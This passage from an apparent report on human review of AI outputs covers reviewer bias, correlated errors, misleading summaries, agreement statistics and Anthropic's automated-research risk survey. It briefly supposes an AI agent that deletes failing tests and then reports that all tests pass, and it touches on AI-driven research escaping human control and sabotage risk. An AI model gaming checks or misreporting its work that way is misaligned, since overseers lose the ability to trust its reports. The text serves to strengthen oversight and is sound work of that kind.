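People also reject good advice in other kinds of work. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated the accuracy of their own information. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did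 not establish why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored so far below GPT-4 alone.

A general instruction to be more sceptical may therefore not improve a review, because it would prevent some wrong acceptances but cause additional wrong rejections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In one set of robot tasks that Shi and colleagues used, people working alone correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, but they also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. If the robot could start a fire, most organisations would accept the 15 needless refusals.

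### Does it matter who gave the advice?

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a marking task in which the supplied mark was obviously wrong. Each teacher saw a pupil's work, a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Each teacher was randomly told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system, and then gave their own mark.

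A teacher who kept the supplied mark would have been three points from the fair one. When the supplied mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if the supplied mark was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that this error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger under the AI label. When the supplied mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, with average errors of 1.9 points under the colleague label and 1.8 under the AI label.

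The label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors, although the harsh AI marks are a real concern for pupils. Most of the gap between the teachers' marks and the fair mark appeared regardless of who had supposedly given the advice, even though teachers only had to count the correct answers. Sánchez cites an experiment with a similar result, in which wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A first reviewer's verdict can therefore mislead a second reviewer in much the same way as a machine's.

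Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers may take harshness as a sign of competence. Teachers who rated the AI's ability highly tended to leave more of its harsh marks in place. However, they gave these ratings after marking, so the ratings can't establish why they marked as they did.

### Checks that could not find the fault

Reviewers can also work hard but check the wrong things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people supervising an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*. In two tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants had to get the code through the checks before handing it over, but they had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

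The reviewers fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result. In the other 43 they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had relied on the automatic checks alone.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty code passed the automatic checks | 71 |
| The participant made at least one further check | 65 |
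| A check addressed a specific requirement of the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| The participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without a targeted test. General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code, accounted for the most missed faults. In one task, the agent's program for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants had such evidence on the screen but did not realise what it meant.

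The success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall 39% is a poor guide to other work. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The participants often treated a passing check as proof, even though somebody else had chosen the pass mark. One said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) describes the same habit among experienced developers. Some of the 17 interviewed used test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, partly because the code was difficult to review. The habit is risky when the tests cover only part of what the code has to do, as in some SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

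### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

A second reviewer can catch some of what the first misses, but reviewers often share errors, and both may have seen the same AI suggestion. If each misses 10% of bad outputs, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% when their misses are independent, and more when they tend to miss the same ones.

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes in safety-critical work, has formulas for this. Swain and Guttmann published them in 1983 in a handbook for nuclear power plants. If p is the second reviewer's usual miss rate, the chance that this reviewer also misses an output the first has missed is

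- (1 + 19p)/20 at low dependence
- (1 + 6p)/7 at moderate dependence
- (1 + p)/2 at high dependence

If the first reviewer misses 10% of the bad outputs (p = 0.1), then at moderate dependence the second reviewer misses 1.6/7, or about 23%, of those. About 2.3% of the bad outputs (0.1 × 0.23) therefore get past both reviewers. At high dependence, the second reviewer misses 55% of what the first missed, so 5.5% get past both.

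Each formula has the form p + r(1 − p), where r is 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. If both reviewers have the same miss rate, r is the correlation between their misses, so a measured correlation can be used as r. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people working alone and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

| Relation between the reviewers' misses | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
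|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low dependence | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate dependence | 23% | 2.3% |
| Correlation of 0.41 (person and model) | 47% | 4.7% |
| High dependence | 55% | 5.5% |
| Correlation of 0.60 (two models) | 64% | 6.4% |
| Complete dependence | 100% | 10% |

By this calculation, adding a person to a model would cut misses by about half, and adding a second model would cut them by a little over a third. If their errors were independent, either would cut misses by 90%. The comparison is only rough. The measured correlations cover all wrong answers, not just missed problems, and come from questions chosen because models often fail on them. The human verdicts also combined three people's answers.

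People's advantage over a second model may disappear once they see AI suggestions. The accuracy figures that Shi and colleagues report imply that the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 when people worked alone to about 0.62 when they saw its candidate answers. The correlation with Gemini's errors, on its smaller questions, rose from about 0.41 to 0.68. The errors of people who had a model's help were about as correlated with that model's errors as the two models' errors were with each other, although the groups were not randomised.

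### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency looked for fraud in benefit claims with software called MiDAS, and the human and software steps used the same faulty figures. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal over the system, MiDAS followed logic trees that could produce a fraud finding because a claimant had not returned a questionnaire or had chosen certain multiple-choice answers. Agency staff took part in some cases, and MiDAS decided others alone until the agency ended that practice in August 2015.

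The agency later re-examined both groups of cases. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that a first review of 22,427 cases overturned 93% of them. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, on the website of the small-business association SBAM, gives the final figures.

| | Software alone | Software, then an investigator |
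|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports 6,872 reversals among the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement, or 47.5%, which is close to the final rate of 44%.

Cases with human involvement were reversed about half as often, but that involvement may not have caused the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. It is also unclear how much the staff did. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes these cases as having later "included involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant", which could mean a fresh investigation or just a letter and a signature.

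Wage averaging helps explain why the findings with staff involvement failed. In 72% of the reversals in the interim count, the agency had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no earnings after that. Averaging turns this into $500 a week for the whole quarter, so every week of unemployment looks like a week of hidden income. An investigator who carefully compares the claimant's report with the averaged figure will find a discrepancy every time, and so will a second investigator with the same file. The employer's record of which weeks the person worked would settle the question.

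### Arranging the review step

Whoever organises a review has to decide what reviewers see first. The heart-sound trial gives no support for the idea that a first independent verdict improves the final one, although other tasks might give a different result. The first verdict is still worth recording. Suppose reviewers working alone are right 75% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent of the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, the two disagree on

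0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30%

of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, they disagree on 50%. An organisation could notice such a rise even if no individual reviewer did. Sánchez proposes disagreement rates as a safety indicator but notes that nobody has yet validated them for this purpose. They would also miss any errors that the AI and the reviewers share. An organisation that has both verdicts can send the disagreements to a third person who doesn't know which verdict was the machine's, instead of leaving the first reviewer to give way.

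Another option is to show reviewers the evidence without the conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received its search results without its verdict. Their own third condition shows that this kind of help can easily become a verdict again. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying what was missing.

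The Michigan cases show the harm of having no separate source of information. But having one is not enough. The Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers in front of them and still stayed close to the wrong mark. Useful evidence also went unused in the failed AI agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied. An AI annotator found that 72% of the records contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A reviewer who receives the contradicting entry together with the agent's claim has a better chance of catching the error than one who receives a long log and a final report. For code, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the interface could list the requirements that the automatic checks leave untested, though they did not try this.

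The evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they take longer is weaker than it looks. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time went into repairing the fault. Shi and colleagues found that even large increases in the time people took did not consistently make them more accurate.

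How people use the time seems to matter more. After three tasks, the coding participants saw how their solutions had done, and in the next three they fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to make additional checks, but more of their checks addressed the requirements, and they recognised the faults more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Keystrokes and clicks are a poor measure of this effort. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they fixed the fault, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. Perhaps they spent the extra time reading.

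An organisation could also reserve reviewers' time for cases in which the AI is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that people make less effort when they see a confident AI prediction, so a reviewer may add little in those cases. Choosing which cases to review is difficult, however. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for deciding, mostly from confidence scores, whether to use the person's answer or the model's. Even with the best rule for each set-up, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than when always using the better of the two.

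Reviewers also seem to pay less attention after seeing correct work. Coding participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds up, the seeded errors that organisations use to test reviewers might also help keep them alert.

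Training alone may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had no added errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

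## Summarising findings into a judgement

The person who decides whether to release a model or pay a claim usually reads a summary of the verdicts, such as a count, a rating or a few sentences, rather than the verdicts themselves. Suppose 20 reviewers judge whether a system is safe: 12 say yes, three say "probably", one says no and four don't reply. A summary might read "15 of 16 reviewers considered the system safe", which counts "probably" as yes and leaves the missing replies out of the total. If the writer also counts the missing replies as yes, the figure becomes 19 of 20. The decision-maker can't tell from either figure that only 12 of the 20 gave a clear yes.

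A summary also separates its readers from the evidence. Naito argues in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human review, that knowing where a statement came from helps a reader tell whether it reports a measurement, an expert's considered judgement or speculation, and check it accordingly. Without the source, the reader must judge from the wording alone. Naito expects this to make review slower, but nobody has measured by how much.

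### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". AI models that do research on their own could speed up progress, above all in AI itself, until people lose control of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave this claim much support. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, but only a score below 0.6 would have helped rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. It scored close to the maximum on most tasks in another set. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and almost every step between the questionnaire and the rating lost information.

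The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model work through long tasks). The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. People who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to give the same answer, and the difference could not be recovered later. If sixteen people had all put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely", although a 40% chance of having crossed a safety threshold is hardly reassuring.

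METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats this as a significant weakness. It recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%) or letting people enter any percentage. METR also doubts that staff can judge such questions accurately, because its own trials with software developers made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. A smaller concern is that one heading in the questionnaire referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards low answers.

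Anthropic (2026) reports the first answers in the system card, the technical document released with the model. Eleven people chose "unlikely", three thought the replacement likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many affirmative answers would count against the model. It expected a model that had crossed the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of the company's work, but it is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as many.

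Anthropic then contacted the five. Several had given other answers that conflicted with this one, such as that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Questioning people who contradict themselves is reasonable, but Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied a higher risk, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR received summaries of the conversations and saw no reason to think staff had come under strong pressure.

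After the follow-up, four of the five put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, but the summaries counted this as a "no". Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be a good reason to discard the original answer, but not to replace it with a "no".

| Stage or document | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 "unlikely", 3 "likely", 2 "already possible" |
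| After the follow-up | 15 "unlikely", 1 without a direct answer |
| System card, section on the survey | The 11, 3 and 2, followed by an explanation that covers all five |
| System card, shorter summaries | None of the 16 believed it |
| *Risk Report*, section on automated research | None of the participants believed it |
| *Risk Report*, executive summary | No mention of the survey; risk "very low" |

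Readers of the whole system card would learn that five people had first answered differently, but readers of only the later report would not. That report also leaves out the word "modest". METR points out that this slightly overstates the result, since claiming that the model would fall short after any improvements is stronger than claiming it would fall short after modest ones. The report does mention the 50% when it describes the question, so an attentive reader could work out that "none" meant "none above 50%". The same table entry gives the staff's estimates of their own productivity gains as a range, from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%, so there was evidently room to show the spread of answers to this question too.

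### From the survey to "very low"

Even a perfect survey about entry-level researchers would not have shown how likely a catastrophe was. METR says two other steps in the argument also needed more support. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming models would automate it before, say, dangerous biology. METR thinks this is probably right but wanted to see the argument. Anthropic also treated the absence of full automation as sufficient reassurance, but progress could still accelerate dramatically if AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

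The shorter texts also expressed less of the doubt. In the system card, Anthropic calls the case against entry-level replacement "more tenuous than for any previous model" and describes a grey zone in which the margin to the threshold is unclear. The relevant section of the later report says only that such replacement was harder to rule out than for past models. The executive summary describes the model as far from being able to fully automate research in key domains. These statements are consistent, because replacing a junior researcher is a lower threshold than automating a whole field. But a decision-maker who reads only the executive summary won't learn that the lower threshold was already in doubt. Anthropic did act on the doubt by preparing a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, a step its policy requires once a model crosses the threshold.

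METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations supported this and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any of the fields in question.

The rating was therefore probably right, although the summary behind it was wrong. The outcome of a judgement is a poor test of how somebody reached it. Some of the reassuring evidence also emerged only after the model's release, so it could not have supported the decision to release it. When deciding whether to release a more dangerous model, the decision-maker would have only the survey and whatever other evidence existed by then.

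METR suggested saying, more accurately, that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. It then published two versions of its review. In the second, METR assumed that Anthropic would make the missing answer clear and restore the word "modest", so it dropped the two corresponding objections. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the reviews, but it let them appear without redactions.

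A blog post from outside Anthropic on a later report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), drops the word "very". It says the rating for automated research "stays" at "low", with less conviction than before, but compared with February's "very low", that would be an increase. The discrepancy arises partly because the February report also called the risk "low for the time being" in its discussion of capabilities. A reader who wants to track a rating over time has to compare the original tables, and even then "low" and "very low" have no numbers attached.

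### Judging from agents' summaries

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken, allows a rough comparison between judging from summaries and judging from the evidence. Two reviews covered the same 286 suspect tasks. In the first, AI agents examined each task several times and could run the tests, search the surrounding code and study models' attempts. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the task description, tests and reference solution before consulting the automated analysis.

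The researcher marked 200 tasks as broken and the engineers marked 249, about a quarter more. They differed most on tests that check too little. This was the main fault the engineers named most often in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 (4.1%) in the agent review.

A plausible reason for this is that a test that is too strict fails correct solutions, and those failures appear in the records that the agents studied, while a test that checks too little just produces a pass. Somebody has to compare the tests with the task description to notice what is missing, and if an agent's summary doesn't mention the gap, the researcher who reads it has no sign that the gap exists. OpenAI's figures don't show whether this is what happened.

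The comparison is suggestive at best because the reviews differed in too many other ways. One person made the final judgement in the first review, while the second had five people per task and a procedure for resolving disagreements. The engineers had also been trained on the types of fault, and they eventually saw the automated analysis, so their verdicts were not independent of it.

The higher count is not necessarily more accurate. A filter had already flagged all 286 tasks as suspect, which may encourage reviewers to find faults. The engineers counted only 249 as broken, even though "not broken" was not their most common label for any task, so the total must also depend on how OpenAI combined their labels and severity ratings. To isolate the effect of the summaries, OpenAI would have to randomly assign similar reviewers to the summaries or the raw material, and use tasks whose faults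 were already known.

OpenAI published both counts next to its overall estimate, so readers can see that one method gave 27% and the other 34%. That range reflects only the disagreement about the flagged tasks. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true figure could be above 34% if the filter missed faults.

### How often AI-written summaries invent and omit

AI systems now write many of the summaries that people rely on, and some of the better measurements of their errors come from medicine. The two kinds of error that matter most are statements the source doesn't support and omissions of important facts.

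In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians compared 104 AI-written summaries with the patient records they were based on. They judged 97, or 93%, to be clinically accurate. The exceptions mostly involved rare illnesses and the order of events over long periods.

In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, using a program that listed the ten most likely omissions in each. Both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25. This result is much less favourable than the 2025 study's, but the two are compatible, because they come from different systems and records, and a summary can be accurate in general and still lack something that matters. The clinicians in the 2025 study were also supposed to consider completeness, but they had to find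 any gaps themselves, whereas those in *OmitEHR* had a list of places to look. A hospital manager who hears only "93% accurate" would probably not guess that nearly every summary might have an important gap.

The number of omissions also depends on the tool used to find them. *OmitEHR* compared its program with a set-up that used a language model to judge what was missing. Each method suggested 250 omissions across the 25 summaries.

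| | *OmitEHR* program | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions confirmed by at least one clinician (of 250) | 141 | 83 |
| Suggestions confirmed by both (of 250) | 71 | 17 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed (of 25) | 24 | 12 |

An organisation that relied on the language model alone would have concluded that about half the summaries had a confirmed gap. Even 24 of 25 is a minimum, because the clinicians saw only ten suggestions per summary from each method. If they had reviewed only the top suggestion, the two methods would have looked about equally good.

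*CARE* (2026) counts errors by sentence. Across three sets of medical summaries, clinicians marked between 2.5% and 6.9% of the summaries' sentences as unsupported. They also marked between 3.3% and 14.6% of the sentences in the source documents as important but missing from the summary. The two ranges have different denominators, so they don't show whether unsupported statements or omissions are more common.

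Error rates also depend on who did the counting. In one set of 228 summary sentences, one clinician found 12 unsupported and the other found six, with only four in common, so the rate is either 5.3% or 2.6%. They agreed much more on omissions in the largest set, where they marked 264 and 259 of 1,808 source sentences, with 222 in common. A single percentage for "errors in AI summaries" would hide these differences.

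### How true statements can reverse their source

A summary can mislead even if it contains no false statement. Suppose a hospital record describes a man whose doctor had prescribed a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. He was admitted with internal bleeding, the hospital stopped the drug, and the bleeding ended. The record warns that he must not restart it before an examination in two weeks. An AI system then writes:

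> The patient has an irregular heartbeat, for which his doctor prescribed a blood thinner. He was admitted with internal bleeding, which has stopped. He went home in good condition.

Every sentence is true, but a family doctor who reads only this may well renew the prescription, which is the opposite of what the record recommends. A summary of an AI agent's log can mislead in the same way. If an agent deletes three failing tests and the other 40 pass, "all 40 tests pass" is true but omits the deletion.

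Checking each sentence of a summary against its source finds inventions, but it won't catch either fault, because the source supports every sentence. To find omissions, a reviewer has to pick out the important statements in the source and look for each one in the summary. This is more work, since the source is longer and the reviewer must decide which statements are important. *CARE* defines a source sentence as omitted only if it is both important and not covered by the summary. Two reviewers can therefore disagree about an omission even when they agree on what the summary contains.

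Whether a fact is important depends on what the reader has to decide. For example, a warning about a blood thinner is essential for the family doctor but irrelevant to the billing department. Anyone who asks for a summary should therefore say what decision it is for, and the person or system that checks the summary needs the same information.

### A few labels spread over 16,384 features

A summary can also make a small amount of human judgement look like a lot. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem where people can inspect only a tiny share of the outputs. To understand a language model, researchers can use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break down its internal activity into thousands of "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as mathematics or misspelled words. There are too many features to examine by hand, so one AI model writes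 an explanation of each and another scores the explanation. There are no reference answers to check the explanations or the scores against.

The DECODE system brings people back into this process. An expert looks at the pieces of text that activate a feature and decides, for example, whether the explanation fits, whether it misses the context, or whether the feature has no coherent pattern. A classifier learns from these decisions and labels the remaining features. Kim and colleagues tested the system with three experts on 16,384 features.

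The method assumes that features with similar profiles belong in the same category, which lets a few labels categorise many features. If that assumption is wrong, mistakes spread just as widely. Suppose the experts label 200 features by hand. Each label decides the category of about 82 features on average, so if the experts mistake a coincidental pattern for a real concept five times, the errors could affect about 400 features in the final result. A reviewer's mistake ordinarily affects one case, but here it affects many, much as a wrong category definition would.

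As a partial safeguard, DECODE uses several classifiers and has experts verify predictions on which the classifiers disagree before the labels spread. This helps with uncertain cases, but the classifiers all learn from the same experts' labels, so a consistent mistake in those labels can make them agree on the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues recognise that agreement among the AI models that write the explanations may similarly reflect a shared bias, and they use several scoring methods to compensate.

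Earlier studies typically inspected around a hundred features by hand and left the rest to AI models. Spreading expert labels with a classifier is probably an improvement, as long as nobody summarises the result as "experts classified 16,384 features". An accurate summary would give the number of features that experts labelled themselves and the rate at which the automatic labels match expert labels on a fresh random sample. Experts would need to label that sample without seeing the classifier's answers. The original hand-labelled features can't serve as the sample because the system selected them for being typical or difficult.

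### What a summary should carry

METR's correction of the survey result still fits into one sentence. A version with most of what a decision-maker needs takes a short paragraph:

Sixteen technical staff answered our question about whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven answered "unlikely" (below 50%, the lowest option), three "likely" and two "already possible". We followed up only with the five who chose "likely" or "already possible". Four of them then put the chance below 50%, and one gave no direct answer. The answers don't show whether staff thought the chance was close to 0% or close to 50%.

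The summary gives each count with its total and reports the missing answer as missing. Stating the question in full keeps readers from mistaking a view about junior researchers for a view about all AI research. It also helps to decide before the survey how many answers of each kind would change the judgement, and to state those numbers in the summary. Otherwise the people who write it can decide after seeing the results that five answers are too few to matter.

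The range should reflect the weakest point in the evidence. Missing answers can be handled by counting them all one way and then all the other. In the example with 20 reviewers, 12 gave a clear yes and four didn't reply, so between 60% and 80% of the panel considered the system clearly safe. The missing replies matter only if the decision would differ between those two figures, in which case somebody should chase them before anyone decides. In the staff survey, the wide range covered by the lowest answer option matters more than the one missing reply, and Anthropic could narrow it only by asking again with finer options.

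Readers also need to be able to check a summary against the evidence. METR found the missing answer and the lost word "modest" because Anthropic had given it the survey questions and details of the follow-up, and nobody could have found either from the public documents alone. A summary should therefore link to the questions, the anonymised individual answers, and a record of any changes to them. Where these have to stay confidential, an outsider with access can check the summary against them and publish the result, as METR did.

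Linking each sentence of an AI-written summary to the passage that supports it makes invented claims easy to spot. The links don't show what the summary omits, so when the decision is important, somebody still has to start from the source and look for what is missing.

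## Measuring how reliable the review is

Many summaries also include a figure meant to show that the review was reliable. The usual figures are how often two reviewers agree, kappa, how often reviewers override the machine, and what share of the outputs a person has looked at. These are easy to calculate because they don't require knowing the right answers, but for the same reason none of them measures how often reviewers are right.

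### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs that two reviewers label the same way. It indicates how likely another reviewer is to reach the same verdict, but it is almost automatically high when bad outputs are rare. Two people who each flag 5% of outputs at random will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them.

Kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

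κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

pₑ is the share of outputs that one reviewer put in a category multiplied by the share that the other put there, summed over all categories. The random flaggers have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, sort 100 outputs as harmful, borderline or fine.

| | B: harmful | B: borderline | B: fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 10 | 7 | 0 |
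| A: borderline | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| A: fine | 0 | 5 | 45 |

The two reviewers agreed on 10 + 21 + 45 = 76 of the 100 outputs. Each reviewer called 17 outputs harmful, 33 borderline and 50 fine, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.17² + 0.33² + 0.50² = 0.388. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.388)/(1 − 0.388), or about 0.61.

Now the organisation merges "harmful" and "borderline" into "needs attention". The 14 outputs split between those categories count as agreements, so agreement rises to 90%. Chance agreement is now 50%, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, although neither reviewer has changed a judgement. The merger causes no problem if staff treat both categories the same way. But if they block harmful outputs and only add a warning to borderline ones, the higher kappa does not show that the reviewers agree on which outputs to block. They agreed on only 10 of the 24 outputs that at least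 one of them called harmful.

Kappa also depends on how common the bad cases are. Statistical guidance from the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical tests, gives the example of 220 people who take both a new test and an older, imperfect one. The tests agree on 95.9% of them, giving a kappa of 0.87. With four times as many healthy people in the group and both tests performing as before, agreement rises to 97.5% while kappa falls to 0.81. The new test is also positive for only 76.8% of the people who test positive on the older one, down from 90.9%. Two reviews may therefore have different kappas only because their mixes of cases differ. The FDA recommends publishing the full table of results and reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately.

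High agreement can also occur when errors all point the same way. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through simulated workdays and used an AI judge to grade them. When the judge graded 1,057 workdays three times each, it gave the same verdict on 98.1% of them (kappa 0.97). People then checked 150 workdays and discussed their disagreements until they had a joint verdict. The judge passed eight workdays that they failed and agreed with them on the rest. Rerunning the judge would not have revealed this leniency. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their published pass rates may be too high because of it.

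### Override rates and the share reviewed

The override rate, which is the share of the machine's answers that a reviewer changes, doesn't by itself show whether the review is any good. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and two reviewers each override it 100 times. One overturns 90 errors and 10 correct answers, which raises accuracy to 98%. The other overturns 10 errors and 90 correct answers, which lowers accuracy to 82%. Both have an override rate of 10%. A rate near zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating.

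The share of outputs reviewed measures effort. It limits how many errors reviewers could have caught, but it doesn't show how many they caught, and it gives little information about the outputs nobody reviewed. If a company checks 200 of 1,000 answers and finds 180 right, it can conclude from those labels alone only that between 18% and 98% of all the answers are right, since the other 800 could all be wrong or all be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the general formula for these limits. An estimate near 90% is justified only if the company drew the 200 at random.

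### Better figures without better review

The easiest way to raise agreement is to leave out the unclear cases. If the organisation drops every output that either reviewer called borderline, 55 of the 100 remain. The reviewers agree on all of them, so kappa is 1. For this reason, the FDA warns against discarding a test's unclear results. One option it suggests is to calculate the figures twice, first counting the unclear results as positive and then as negative. In the example, kappa is 0.80 if "borderline" counts as harmful and 0.50 if it counts as fine. Reporting both figures shows readers that the result depends on the borderline cases.

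Agreement with the machine also rises if reviewers can see its label. Suppose a machine is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer working alone is right on 85%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of cases. If the reviewer sees the machine's label and gives way in half of the disagreements, whoever is right, agreement rises by 11 points, to 89%. The reviewer's accuracy rises by only 2.5 points, to 87.5%, which is still below the machine's, and the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches drops from 85% to 42.5%.

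Such leaks can be accidental. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) used an automatic rule to decide when a supervisor should step in because an AI agent had asked a needless question. To validate the rule, the first author judged 60 episodes, but the episode names contained a suffix that revealed the right answer. Kappa was 0.933 for the first author and 0.900 for a second annotator, who worked with neutral names. The first author reports not having noticed the suffix, and the gap is small enough to be chance, but the suffix could still have influenced the first figure.

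Reusing a sample after fixing the faults found in it makes the repair look more complete than it is. Suppose a definition has 50 gaps, each affecting one output in 500, and reviewers disagree whenever they meet one. About 10 outputs in 100 then cause a disagreement. A first sample of 100 will expose about nine of the 50 gaps. If the organisation closes these and measures agreement on the same sample, it will find no disagreements. On a new sample, the other 41 gaps will still cause about eight disagreements in 100.

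### Re-examining only the disagreements

One way to settle a disagreement between two judges is to ask a third who is right and correct the record. In medicine this is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, and researchers used it widely to evaluate DNA-based tests for infections. Hadgu (2001) calls it "a biased and an unscientific method" in the subtitle of *Discrepant analysis*.

The FDA uses the same 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition, to show what goes wrong. The new test and the older one disagree on nine people. A perfect third test agrees with the new one on eight of the nine, and the investigators change the older test's results to match.

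| | Truth | Before re-testing | After re-testing the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test's results counted as right | 96.4% | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| New test's sensitivity | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| New test's specificity | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |

Re-testing has moved the estimate of sensitivity further from the truth, even though the third test made no mistakes. The two original tests were both wrong about seven of the 211 people they agreed on, but nobody re-tested those seven. Because only disagreements are re-tested, corrections can only raise agreement. As the FDA notes, even a coin flip in place of the third test would raise it. Here, agreement would rise to about 98% on average.

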